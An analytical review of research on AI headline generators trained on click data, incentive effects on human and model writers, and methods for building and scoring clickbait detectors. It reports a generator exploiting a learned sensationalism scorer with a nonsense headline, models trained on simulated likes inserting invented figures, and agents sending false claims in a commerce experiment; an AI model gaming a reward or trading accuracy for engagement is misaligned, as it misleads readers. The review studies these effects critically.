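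The existing checks for changing tastes can't show how serious this is. The November 2024 revision of *LOLA* describes a model that predicts clicks from a numerical representation of each headline. Trained on the earliest 70% of Upworthy's tests, it picked the best headline in 46.25% of the latest tests. When the researchers divided the tests at random, the figure was 46.28%. Upworthy readers' tastes therefore seem to have been stable from 2013 to 2015. But human editors wrote the headlines those readers saw, and the site was not yet full of headlines repeating the same word.

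After launch, Nextdoor compares its reward model's predictions with new clicks every day and retrains the model if accuracy drops by more than 10%. This could reveal that readers have tired of a style, but only after they have received the emails. In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) contrast lasting principles with "transient data patterns". As a remedy, they train the generator on tested explanations of why headlines win.

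### A system that was sensational on purpose

Researchers tried to generate clickbait deliberately before companies worried about generators drifting into it. In *Clickbait?* (2019), Xu, Wu and colleagues argued that a headline should attract readers as well as summarise the article. They built a Chinese headline generator and rewarded it for sensational writing.

They had no click data, so they trained a program to score how sensational a headline was. For sensational examples, they used about 170,000 Tencent News headlines that had drawn many comments. The ordinary examples came from a summarising program, which tended to leave out the exciting phrases. On 100 headlines that 11 people had judged, the scorer was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

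When Xu and colleagues trained a generator only to maximise this score, it produced a nonsensical headline that translates as "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction" and scored 0.99996 out of 1. To fix this, they mixed the reward with ordinary training on real headlines. The generator mostly imitated an article's real headline if it was already sensational, and the reward had more influence if it was dull.

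The resulting headlines were as fluent as the summarising program's. Human judges called 60.8% of them sensational, compared with 42.6% of the summarising program's headlines and 57.8% of the real ones. For a report about black spots in photographs from a Nikon camera, the summarising program gave the main fact, and the new generator added "In Serious Trouble!" before it. The new generator also turned a headline about the trap of economic recovery in India into "Will India become the next China?"

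The generator learned to use questions, curiosity gaps, numbers and emotional words without being explicitly told to. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that this raised ethical questions, but left them for later work. They did not test whether the headlines won clicks. The nonsense headline was an early warning about learned scores, because a scorer that is right two times out of three still makes mistakes that training can teach the generator to exploit.

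### Choosing a headline instead of retraining the writer

A publisher can also use click data to train a program that chooses among several headlines written by people or by an unmodified language model.

*LOLA* takes this approach with headlines by human editors. In the July 2024 version, the best models reached 82–84% accuracy at picking the catchier of two headlines, but only on pairs whose click-through rates differed significantly. People in a survey did no better than chance on such pairs. The task in the November revision is harder: picking the best of all the headlines in a test. The best model, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3, succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

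Because the model is often wrong, *LOLA* uses its predictions only as a starting point for a live test. For example, it might treat a predicted click-through rate of 1% as ten clicks from 1,000 earlier visitors. It then shows each new visitor the headline with the highest plausible click-through rate, and updates its estimates as real clicks arrive. In simulations on Upworthy's data, this won 8–9% more clicks than a standard A/B test when few visitors were available, and 4–5% more when there were many. *LOLA* chooses among the editors' drafts without changing their wording, so the published headlines can become more like clickbait only if the drafts already include it or the editors start imitating the winners.

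Nextdoor's system chooses between a line by ChatGPT and the opening words of a user's post. For one post, ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" This got 56% as many clicks as the opening words, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". Zeng and colleagues thought ChatGPT's line sounded like marketing. The opening words also break off before saying what the petition is about, which accidentally creates a curiosity gap.

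When Nextdoor used ChatGPT's subject lines for every email, visits to the site fell by 6.5% compared with using the opening words of the post. Telling ChatGPT to extract a phrase from the post reduced the loss to 2.8%. Using the reward model to choose between the extracted phrase and the opening words increased visits by 1%, although the model picked the winner only 66.85% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues also tried retraining the generator by fine-tuning a small version of GPT-3 on winning subject lines. The reward model scored the retrained generator's lines at least as high as the opening words in 84% of cases, but most of those lines were exact copies of the opening words. The opening words had won about 60% of the training pairs, so the generator learned to copy them. Retraining moves a generator towards whatever won in its data, which here was mostly people's own plain writing.

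### Why choosing drifts less

Choosing among candidates can make an unusual headline common only if there are a great many of them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyse a system that draws n candidates from a reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Their formula for the resulting probabilities implies that no headline can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. Retraining has no such limit, because exp(reward / β) can be as large as the rewards and β allow.

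Suppose that each of n candidates has a 0.7% chance of containing "shocking", and that the scorer always ranks headlines with the word above those without it. The chosen headline then contains the word whenever at least one candidate does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.993^n. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the chosen headline scores higher than a single fresh candidate on the same reward at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

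| Candidates | Highest possible share with "shocking" | Highest possible win rate against one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 67% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 83% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 91% |
| 82 | 43.8% | 99% |

Even with a scorer based on a single word, a publisher would have to choose among about 82 candidates to match the drift in vocabulary that Wang, Sudhir and Zhou found. But most of the possible gain in predicted clicks comes from the first few candidates, so a publisher that chooses among five headlines can gain a good deal with little change in vocabulary.

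The comparison also holds for KL divergence, a broader measure of drift and the one that β multiplies in the training objective. It is zero when the new system writes exactly as the reference model does. Beirami and colleagues prove that choosing among n candidates produces a divergence of at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for two candidates and 0.81 for five. The rise of "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7% alone requires a divergence of at least about 1.5.

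A higher predicted reward may not bring more clicks. At Nextdoor, the average reward score rose by 18% with two ChatGPT candidates and 42% with five. In a live test, using more than two candidates brought no clear improvement over using two, though Zeng and colleagues suspect that a technical difference in the experiment added noise.

Baidu combined retraining a headline generator with selecting among its candidate headlines. Fine-tuning the generator on headlines with high click-through rates, without selection, lowered live clicks by 1.5% compared with the original headlines. Adding a program that selected candidates using live clicks turned this into a gain of 1.37%. Retraining the generator with the full reward raised the gain to 2.28%, and a better selection program raised it to 2.57%. Retraining can therefore add clicks beyond those gained by selection, at least when the reward includes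 a faithfulness check.

Chen and colleagues argue that their headlines aren't clickbait because the time users spent reading also rose, by 0.87%. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if the figure is total reading time, it rose less than clicks did, and readers spent slightly less time on each article they opened.

Choosing among a generator's headlines no longer protects against a drift towards clickbait if developers train the generator on the chosen ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest this as a future step, repeatedly fine-tuning the generator on the headlines that the reward model scores highest. Suppose that a scorer picks one of two candidates, always favouring the word "shocking", and that the developer retrains the generator after each round to match the chosen headlines. The share of headlines containing the word would roughly double each round at first, from 0.7% to 1.4%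 and then 2.8%. It would reach 36% after six rounds and 59% after seven.

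## What attention incentives do to other text by people and models

Two experiments partly test whether the drift towards clickbait comes only from the way developers train headline generators, or also appears in people who earn money from clicks and in models that write other kinds of text. In one, freelance writers offered a bonus for clicks left information out but did not make more factual errors. In the other, a small language model trained to win likes nearly tripled the share of its posts containing numbers that were not in the source, while a second model's share fell.

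### Freelancers with a bonus for clicks

For *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) hired 149 freelancers through the online marketplace Fiverr. Each summarized four recent studies on cancer, sleep, vaccines or the climate for the general public, using one or two pages of material about each study. The summaries each had a headline and three sentences. One writer sent the same summary for two studies, leaving 595 different summaries.

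Most writers earned $20, with a possible $5 bonus. Each worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Informing:** Serra-Garcia asked for accurate information and paid the bonus if a reader then answered questions about the research correctly.
- **Clicks:** She asked writers to make people want to read more and paid if a reader chose to.
- **Sharing:** She asked for as many shares as possible and paid if a reader thought the summary would be among the most shared.

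Coders split each summary into single pieces of information and compared them with the writer's material, without knowing which bonus the writer had been offered. With the informing bonus, summaries averaged 4.3 accurate pieces, 0.35 inaccurate pieces and 0.84 new pieces, which were not in the material. With the click bonus, new content replaced about 0.6 accurate pieces per summary, and with the sharing bonus it replaced more than 0.8. The number of inaccurate pieces barely changed.

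The writers mostly cut details of how the research was done and what it found. With the informing bonus, 48% of summaries mentioned who or what the scientists had studied, compared with 39% for the click bonus and 34% for the sharing bonus. More summaries addressed the reader directly, as in "you will learn how to sleep better". Exclamation marks appeared in 28% of them instead of 5%.

Serra-Garcia then had 1,043 people answer questions using only the summaries. They got 57% right when the writer had worked for the informing bonus. Scores were about 5.5 percentage points lower with the click bonus and about 7 points lower with the sharing bonus. Correct answers fell most on questions about who or what the scientists had studied, from 51% to 38%.

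Other readers saw eight summaries in a list, like posts on social media, and could open any of them to see the writer's full material. They opened 20% of the summaries written for the informing bonus, 25% of those written for clicks and 24% of those written for shares. People who opened a summary could afterwards answer about 82% of the questions.

So the click bonus left most readers knowing less but persuaded more of them to read on. The published averages give a rough idea of the balance:

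- Informing bonus: 20% of readers score 82% and the other 80% score 57%, for an average of 62%.
- Click bonus: 25% of readers score 83% and the other 75% score 51.5%, for an average of 59%.

Serra-Garcia estimates the overall loss at 2.8 points, which is marginally significant. At these scores, about a third of readers would have had to click for the click bonus to do no harm on average. The loss was smaller when readers had to answer from memory, because they forgot many details even when the summary included them.

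### Why omission misled readers

An average score hides what most people believed afterwards. One of the studies found that a compound in vegetables such as broccoli slowed the growth of tumours, but the scientists had tested it on mice and human cells, and a person would need to eat more than six pounds of vegetables a day to get enough of it. A summary that omits the mice and the six pounds can be accurate and still lead someone to buy the vegetables.

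Serra-Garcia checked for this by asking 501 more readers whether doctors officially recommended five behaviours mentioned in the summaries. Doctors recommended only the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, while the other four behaviours rested on early findings. Even with the informing bonus, between 50% and 72% of readers thought these four were official advice, so short summaries of early research seem to mislead people. The click bonus significantly raised a combined measure of these beliefs and of readers' intentions to change their own or other people's behaviour, although the separate effects were only marginally significant.

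Readers of the click and sharing summaries were also about 3 points more likely to overestimate how typical the participants were of the US population. Vague descriptions of the sample seem to have encouraged this mistake, whereas readers given no description made more random errors. UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform* describes readers getting the wrong idea "even when what they read isn't factually wrong".

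The freelancers could probably earn the bonus just by leaving things out, because readers click on summaries that raise a question without answering it, and writing one doesn't require inventing anything. Serra-Garcia acknowledges that the freelancers may also have been more careful because they knew they were in a research study, and that people may distort research more freely on their own accounts. Still, the headlines written for clicks or shares resembled real ones about the same studies. About 44% of their content was accurate information from the material, compared with 60% in news headlines, 50% in blogs and 31% in tweets, and outright misreporting was rare in all of them.

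The finding about factual errors is narrow, though, because the coders called a statement inaccurate only if it misreported the material or left out something important from it. They counted a statement about anything else as new content, whether it was true or false. In a separate count, the sharing bonus raised the proportion of summaries that drew an unsupported conclusion, such as telling readers to change their diet, from 29% to 41%. That increase was marginally significant, and Serra-Garcia reports no comparable increase for the click bonus.

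### The same request to GPT-3.5

The freelancers' instructions and bonus changed together, so we can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the request. Serra-Garcia also tested the request alone. In early 2023, she had GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model, write 360 summaries of the same studies. One version of the prompt asked for informative text, another for text that would make readers want to read more, and a third for text that people would share on social media. She gave the model no feedback and did not train it.

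Asking for interesting text raised clicks from 17% to 22%, the same five-point gain that the freelancers achieved. Readers who saw only the summary scored 1.6 points lower, but the data are compatible with anything from no change to a loss of about 5 points. Only the request for shareable text caused a clear loss, of 4.7 points.

GPT-3.5 may have done less harm because it stayed closer to its source material. Its informative summaries averaged 5.4 pieces of information, of which 5.2 were accurate, and asking it to write interesting ones added almost nothing new. It did leave out a familiar detail, who or what the scientists had studied, and correct answers about this fell from 69% to 62%.

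These results are weak evidence about current models, but they are a useful baseline for training. Asking a model to be interesting can win some clicks with a small downside. The model in this test got no feedback on which of its summaries won, so it could not do more of what worked.

### Models trained to please a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, on an audience's choices. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. The posts are the closest to headlines. For these, El and Zou asked the models for a post about a news article "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

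The training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote two posts about the same article.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 20 different characters. Each character commented on both posts and chose one to like.
3. Training made the post with the most likes more probable. This is called rejection fine-tuning, because it discards the losing post.
4. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

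El and Zou trained Qwen and Llama on 1,024 articles and tested them on 1,024 others. After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained Qwen in 57.5% of comparisons. In the abstract, they report this as a 7.5% engagement boost accompanied by 188.6% more disinformation. The share of posts flagged as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's posts also became slightly more popular, winning 52.4% of comparisons, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

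El and Zou repeated the training with a second audience, defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The table gives the share of posts flagged as disinformation for each audience.

| Model and audience | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, characters with biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, characters with biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
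| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

The untrained models had learned from neither audience, so their rates should be the same in both versions. But Qwen's two rates differ by one point and Llama's by almost two, presumably because the models wrote fresh posts each time. Llama's fall of 2.25 points is only a little larger than that difference, so it could be mostly chance. Qwen's rise of 3.1 points is harder to dismiss as chance, and the rise appeared for both audiences with text feedback, though for only one with rejection fine-tuning.

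Populist language in campaign speeches became more common for both models and both audiences, rising, for example, from 26.7% to about 30% of Qwen's speeches with the first audience. Misleading sales pitches also became more common but stayed under 4%. Posts encouraging dangerous or illegal acts increased with the first audience and decreased slightly, on average, with the second. Some comparisons in the abstract combine different training runs. For example, it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from Llama with rejection fine-tuning with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from Llama with text feedback.

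### Doubts about the audience and the judge

Simulated readers, not people, chose the posts used for training. The first audience included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, both played by GPT-4o-mini. The characters saw the two posts without the article, so they couldn't penalise a post for an invented number. Readers in a headline test also choose without seeing the article. Real users might recognise a false claim or read a correction in the replies, and El and Zou accept that this could reduce the problem.

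Models are also mediocre at predicting what people like. Jung and An asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to predict from titles which short videos drew more likes per view, and it was right 60.6% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on real likes reached 71.8%. They also cite a 2026 study by Maiorano in which a panel of ten simulated personas ranked Upworthy headlines less accurately than a single prompt about a generic reader. A generator trained on a simulated audience may learn the preferences of the model simulating it, which only partly match the public's.

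There is some evidence that people share the simulated audience's tastes in sales pitches. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. The significance calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, which overstates the evidence because each person made many choices and about 19 people judged each pair. Nobody ran a similar test on the social media posts.

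GPT-4o was also used to measure disinformation, by checking each post for numbers or other quantitative claims absent from the source. In the published example, an article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a post by a model trained with text feedback puts the figure at 80. This test misses invented quotations and can flag true numbers that came from elsewhere.

El and Zou checked the judge against human labels on 20 posts, ten that it had flagged and ten that it had passed. It was right on nine of the ten in each group. Because the judge passed nearly all posts, its errors on passed posts affect the estimated rate most. If one in ten passed posts contained an added number, the true rate would have risen from about 11% to 14%, a much smaller increase proportionally than from 1.66% to 4.79%. Ten posts are far too few to establish or rule out that error rate.

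The experiment also lacks a control group of models trained on posts picked at random, so it is hard to tell whether Qwen changed because the audience liked added numbers or because fine-tuning on its own posts made it more careless. Each winning post was chosen from two, so even if every character always preferred the post with an added number, such posts would be at most twice as common among the winners as among all posts, or about 3.3%. Qwen's rate after text feedback was 4.79%. The excess could be luck, but the characters' preferences don't easily account for all of it.

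No independent replication of *Moloch's Bargain* seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest study is *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents ran competing businesses and emailed one another. A classifier marked 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims that the agents could have checked. Agents were more likely to send such emails when they were low on stock or had just received one. More capable models were no less likely to send them. The researchers had not designed the setting to provoke deception. The results support the idea that competing models sometimes say false things, but the experiment didn't test whether training on an audience's approval makes them do so more often.

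### Why one study found omission and the other invention

The findings differ partly because the researchers counted different things. If a text adds a statistic that its source doesn't mention, Serra-Garcia's coders would record new content, while El and Zou's judge would record disinformation. The freelancers did add more new content, but the published counts don't show how much of it was false. El and Zou did not measure what the posts left out, so their models may have dropped important facts too.

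The rewards also differed. Leaving out a fact can win clicks because readers click to get what the summary doesn't provide, whereas a like rewards the post itself. The simulated characters had nothing to open, so there was no reason to withhold facts and some reason to add a striking detail. The freelancers' sharing bonus, which is closer to a like than to a click, was the one that seemed to increase unsupported conclusions.

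The human and model writers also differed before anyone rewarded them. Small language models make up numbers by accident, whereas a freelancer has to decide to do it. The untrained Llama did so in 6–8% of its posts, despite the instruction to stay faithful to the facts. Training can make these errors more or less common, depending on whether they happen to occur in posts the audience likes. That could explain why training had opposite effects on Qwen and Llama, but El and Zou did not test this.

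The drift therefore also occurs in text other than headlines and in human writing, though its form depends on what is rewarded. The generator trained on Upworthy's tests mostly learned to use certain words, with "shocking" in nearly half its headlines. A developer who guards against only one form will miss the others. For example, a check like Baidu's that the article supports every statement would catch the wrong death toll in Quetta but pass a summary that never mentions the mice.

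### Headline suggestions in newsrooms

Newsrooms already use language models to suggest headlines, but there is little public evidence of the effects. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* compares headline tests with and without AI suggestions from January to June 2025. Chartbeat sells both the testing software and the AI feature. It did not randomly assign newsrooms to use the feature, so its figures show only correlations. Users labeled the AI headlines themselves, which Chartbeat warns may make the figures less accurate.

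In tests that included AI headlines, an AI headline won 27% of the time and the original headline won 26%. Chartbeat does not explain the other 47%. Winning AI headlines raised the click-through rate by an average of 55%, compared with 50% for winners in tests without AI. Across all tests, including those the original headline won, the average gain was 32% with AI and 6% without.

The AI headlines themselves can explain only part of the gain in the last comparison. If they won 27% of tests with an average gain of 55%, they contributed about 15 of the 32 points. The other 17 points must come from tests that an AI headline didn't win, and that is almost three times the average gain in tests without AI. Chartbeat suggests that seeing AI headlines helps editors explore new wording or sharpen their instincts. It is just as possible that newsrooms using the feature test more headlines, choose more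 promising stories or started with weaker headlines.

Chartbeat also counts engaged clicks, where the visitor reads the page for a sustained period. Winning AI headlines raised these by 68%, compared with 54% for winning headlines made without AI. This is mild evidence against the worry that AI headlines attract people who leave at once. It can't show whether the headlines withhold information, because a click also counts as engaged when the visitor has to read most of the article to find a missing fact.

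## Building and testing a clickbait detector

A headline generator can write more headlines in a day than people can judge, so its developers need a detector to check the output for drift toward clickbait. They have to decide what information the detector gets, whether it outputs a label or a score, and how it reaches its answer. Published detectors score from 0.3 to above 0.9 on F1, the most common measure, but much of that range comes from differences between the tests.

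### Headline alone, or headline and article

Most detectors use only the headline. Kuntur, Ningrum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clickbait detection* that this is practical because many people judge a story by its headline alone, so a warning has to come before they open the article. They add that a program can process a short text quickly.

A headline-only detector can recognise exaggerated wording, and can sometimes tell that something is missing, but it can't tell whether the article supports the headline. For example, "Council votes to repair the old pool" might appear above an article reporting that the council voted to close the pool. A better model wouldn't solve this, because the headline is plainly worded and complete, and even a careful person who saw only the headline would accept it.

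Giving the detector the article helps only if the detector compares the right things. *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Approach for Detecting Low-Quality Documents* (2026) reviews earlier programs for finding headlines that don't match their articles, some of which measured how similar the title was to the body. Low similarity can reveal a headline about a different subject, but the false pool headline would probably score high, because the article also mentions the council, the old pool and the cost of repairs.

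*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) describes a method that compares meanings instead. It looks for misleading differences between what a reader would conclude from the headline and picture alone and what a reader would conclude from the full article. Someone who saw only the false pool headline would expect the pool to stay open, while someone who read the article would know that it was closing. The same comparison could catch a summary of the broccoli study that doesn't mention the mice.

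An option that takes less compute is to shorten the article first. The detector in *Prompt-tuning for Clickbait Detection via Text Summarization* (2024) uses the headline and a generated summary. A summary may leave out the detail that contradicts the headline.

The test labels also have to take the article into account, or detecting a contradiction between headline and article won't improve a detector's score. The Webis judges saw only the tweets. For *A Novel Contrastive Learning Method for Clickbait Detection on RoCliCo* (2023), annotators labelled 8,313 Romanian news items using both title and body, and they could label an item as ordinary despite typical signs of clickbait in the title if the body matched it. Videos may need even more evidence. *YTClickbait21K* cites earlier work on YouTube that needed the video's content, the comments and user profiles because titles alone were unreliable.

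### A label or a score

A yes-or-no label is enough for blocking a headline, but a score lets developers rank several headlines and choose their own threshold. Most detectors that give labels calculate a score first and compare it with a threshold, often 0.5.

What a detector's score means depends on the labels used to train it. If the detector was trained on people's average ratings of clickbait strength, a score of 0.6 means the headline is probably fairly strong clickbait. If it was trained on yes-or-no labels, 0.6 is closer to a 60% chance that the headline would be labeled clickbait. A headline that is mild but unmistakable clickbait could score low on the first detector and high on the second.

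### Four ways to build a detector

The oldest approach uses hand-made features, which are properties of the text that a program can count. Michaluk and colleagues list 25, including the number of words, the share of capital letters, superlatives, question marks and how easy the text is to read. They also combine some of these into a "baitness" score, which averages four parts: eye-catching punctuation and numbers, curiosity, emotion and ease of reading. The curiosity part is:

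curiosity = √( (second-person pronouns + 2 × superlatives + speculative words + bait phrases) / 4 )

The fraction can't go above 1. "What the council just decided about the old pool" scores 0 for curiosity if none of its words is on the list of bait phrases. "You won't be able to swim at the old pool after March" scores 0.5 because it contains "you". So the headline that withholds the news gets a lower curiosity score than the one that reveals it. Features like these are fast to compute and easy to inspect, but they measure style.

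Another approach starts with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Developers get embeddings of headlines from an existing model, then train a separate, simpler program to use them to classify each headline as clickbait or ordinary. Michaluk and colleagues use XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Creating the embeddings can be the slow part. Kuntur and colleagues needed 12,863 seconds for 40,000 headlines, or about a third of a second each.

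Developers can also fine-tune an encoder, a language model that represents text instead of writing it. The best-known encoder is BERT, and RoBERTa is a later variant of it. Developers add a final layer that outputs the label, then train the whole model on labelled headlines. This adapts the representation to clickbait, whereas a ready-made embedding stays fixed.

Prompting a large language model is the easiest approach and requires no training. Michaluk and colleagues define clickbait in their prompt and instruct the model to judge only the title and answer 0 or 1. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt adds some labelled examples.

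### Precision, recall and squared error

Detectors that give labels can make two kinds of mistake, flagging an ordinary headline or missing a piece of clickbait. The usual measures are:

- Precision is the share of flagged headlines that really are clickbait.
- Recall is the share of all clickbait headlines that the detector flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high. A precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.1 gives an F1 of just 0.18.

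When a detector gives each headline a score, researchers often measure its error with mean squared error. They subtract the judges' score from the detector's score for each headline, square the difference and average the results. If the detector predicts 0.5 for a headline that judges rated 0.7, the squared error is 0.04. A lower average is better, and squaring makes large errors count for much more than small ones.

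Accuracy, the share of a detector's labels that are correct, can be misleading when clickbait is rare. In the Clickbait Challenge 2017, one detector was 76% accurate although it found only 1.2% of the clickbait. It flagged almost nothing, and because about 76% of the tweets were not clickbait, most of its labels were correct.

### The Clickbait Challenge

A hundred teams registered for the contest and 13 submitted a working detector. Teams could train on 19,538 Webis tweets, and the organisers tested the detectors on another 18,979 that the teams never saw. Teams also had the linked articles, but the runner-up used only the text of the tweet, which makes sense given how the judges had rated the tweets.

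Zhou's detector won with a mean squared error of 0.033. It also had the best F1, 0.683, with a precision of 0.719 and a recall of 0.650. It took less than four minutes to run. The slowest entry took 114 hours and was one of five with an error above 0.0735, which is the error from giving every tweet the average score.

No detector could have reached zero error, because each tweet's score is the average of only five people's opinions. If these averages are about as reliable as the judges' yes-or-no shares, whose reliability was estimated earlier at 0.74, chance differences between judges account for an error of about 0.019. By that rough calculation, Zhou's detector achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement over always predicting the average score across all tweets.

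In 2025, Mordecki and colleagues reported a best F1 of 0.74 on this corpus, from a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Some influential papers report nearly perfect scores on other datasets, which Mordecki and colleagues attribute to shortcuts in the data.

### Recent detectors

Michaluk and colleagues combined embeddings with 15 hand-made features. On a held-out tenth of their data, this hybrid reached an F1 of 0.91, with a precision of 0.922 and a recall of 0.896. The features alone reached 0.82 and the embeddings alone 0.86. Google's Gemini-3 Flash scored 0.84 with a few-shot prompt.

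The features may not fully explain the hybrid's lead over embeddings alone, because the hybrid also used a shorter embedding, with 1,000 numbers instead of 3,072. Kuntur and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later replaced the 15 features with two summary scores, one for bait and one for informativeness. On a similar sample, they got only 0.84 to 0.86, depending on the classifier. Both teams pooled several datasets, so their detectors may have scored higher by recognising which dataset a headline came from.

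Scores are lower on Croatian headlines. Anđelić and colleagues fine-tuned BERTić, an encoder trained on Croatian and closely related languages, which reached an F1 of 0.78. A BERT trained on many languages reached 0.71, and the best prompted model reached 0.73. The headlines came from 30 news sites and people judged every one, so the detectors had fewer shortcuts.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Acting Flatterers via LLMs Sycophancy*, make use of a known weakness of language models, their tendency to agree with whatever position the user suggests. Their detector works in four steps:

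1. GPT-4o rates the headline's credibility from 0 to 100. If the rating is below 30 or above 70, the program asks for a new one, so that there is room for it to move both ways.
2. GPT-4o writes one argument defending the headline and one criticising it, and gives a new rating after each. The defence should raise the rating by at least 10 points, to 55 or more. The criticism should lower it to 45 or less. If an argument falls short, GPT-4o explains why and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
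3. Three BERT encoders represent the headline and the two arguments. Training uses the ratings to bring the headline's representation closer to the defence and move it away from the criticism.
4. A final layer combines these representations into a label.

With GPT-4o writing its arguments, the detector was 94.5%, 87.5% and 73.8% accurate on three datasets. The strongest competing detector, from *Multiview clickbait detection via jointly modeling subjective and objective preference* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2023), reached 92.5%, 86.2% and 71.1%. The largest gain, 2.7 percentage points on the third dataset, came from a test of only 200 headlines, so it amounts to five or six more correct answers. When a small Llama model wrote the arguments instead, the detector did worse than Shi and colleagues' on all three datasets.

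Zhang and colleagues also report an F1 for clickbait of 95.8% on their first dataset, which can't be right. That test had 244 clickbait headlines among 717, and the detector made about 40 errors. The F1 would be highest if every error were a false alarm, and even then it would be only 92.4%. Their average F1 over both classes implies that it was about 91.7%.

### Why prompted models score so differently

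Results differ on whether GPT-4o, prompted with a few examples, detects clickbait better than a fine-tuned BERT. In *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.43 with a few-shot prompt, while a fine-tuned BERT had 0.91. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with eight examples of each class was more accurate than fine-tuned BERT on all three datasets.

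The benchmark's gap is partly an artefact. A detector's accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of its test headlines were clickbait:

share of clickbait = (1 − accuracy) / ( (1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision )

The denominator is the number of mistakes per clickbait headline. The published figures give a clickbait share of 49% for BERT and between 11% and 16% for the prompted models. Either the models were tested on different sets of headlines or the researchers calculated the scores differently, so the scores of 0.43 and 0.91 are not comparable.

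If the difference lies only in the share of clickbait, we can estimate a fairer comparison. GPT-4o's few-shot figures imply that it flagged 53% of the clickbait and 12% of the ordinary headlines. On a test with equal numbers of each, its F1 would be 0.64. BERT would still be well ahead, but its lead would be about half as large. BERT also had the advantage of training on this dataset, in which GPT-4o had written all the clickbait and none of the ordinary headlines.

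Michaluk and colleagues' comparison is more reliable. Their scores for prompted models appear to be averages over both classes, because GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot F1 of 0.71 is lower than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible for a single class. This averaging matters little when the classes are equal in size, and the hybrid also has higher accuracy, at 91% against 84% for Gemini-3 Flash.

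The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Anđelić and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on one set of Croatian headlines with different English prompts. Its F1 was 0.60 with a bare instruction and 0.68 with examples, but 0.30 with a definition and a list of typical features. Since about half of the headlines were clickbait, an F1 of 0.30 means that GPT-4.1 probably caught only about a fifth of the clickbait. With the longer instructions, it seems to have applied a much narrower standard for clickbait. Flagging every headline would have scored about 0.71, higher than GPT-4.1 did with any of these prompts.

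The errors that persisted across prompts show that the models relied on tone. They flagged "Sensation: Niko Kovač is Bayern's new coach" as clickbait even though it gives the news, and missed "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing", which doesn't say who "he" is.

The amount of training data affects how well a trained detector compares with a prompted model. BERT had between 800 and 2,400 training headlines in Zhang and colleagues' tests, while Michaluk and colleagues' hybrid had about 32,000. A prompted model needs no training set, so it does relatively well when labelled headlines are scarce.

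Most of this evidence concerns older models. *Clickbait Detection via Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2023) found that prompted models performed worse than fine-tuned ones on English and Chinese headlines, but the models it tested are now far out of date. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published clickbait tests of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so we don't know whether fine-tuned detectors still outperform the strongest models.

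*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four Chinese models on a related task, rating how misleading headlines were on a five-point scale. Changing only the framing of a headline raised the average rating for all four, but by 1.06 points for DeepSeek and only 0.33 for LongCat. All four ranked the five versions of the headlines in the same order, so their ratings may match on which headline is more misleading but differ on which ones cross a fixed threshold.

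### When clickbait is rare

A detector's precision depends on how common clickbait is in the headlines it checks. Michaluk and colleagues' hybrid detector had a precision of 0.922 on a test with equal numbers of clickbait and ordinary headlines. With 500 of each, it would flag 448 of the clickbait headlines and 38 (7.6%) of the ordinary ones.

Now suppose a publisher runs the hybrid on 1,000 headlines, of which one in ten is clickbait, and it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before:

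1. It flags 89.6% of the 100 clickbait headlines, or about 90.
2. It flags 7.6% of the 900 ordinary headlines, or about 68.
3. It has flagged 158 headlines, and 90 of them are clickbait, so its precision is 57%.

Ordinary headlines now outnumber clickbait nine to one, so the same detector has many more chances to raise false alarms. *Clickbait Identification using Neural Networks* (Thomas, 2017) cites an analysis in which the share of clickbait ranged from 8% to 51% across news publishers. The same detector could therefore be reliable for one publisher and little better than a coin toss for another.

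| Share of clickbait | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 24% (Webis tweets) | 79% | 90% | 0.84 |
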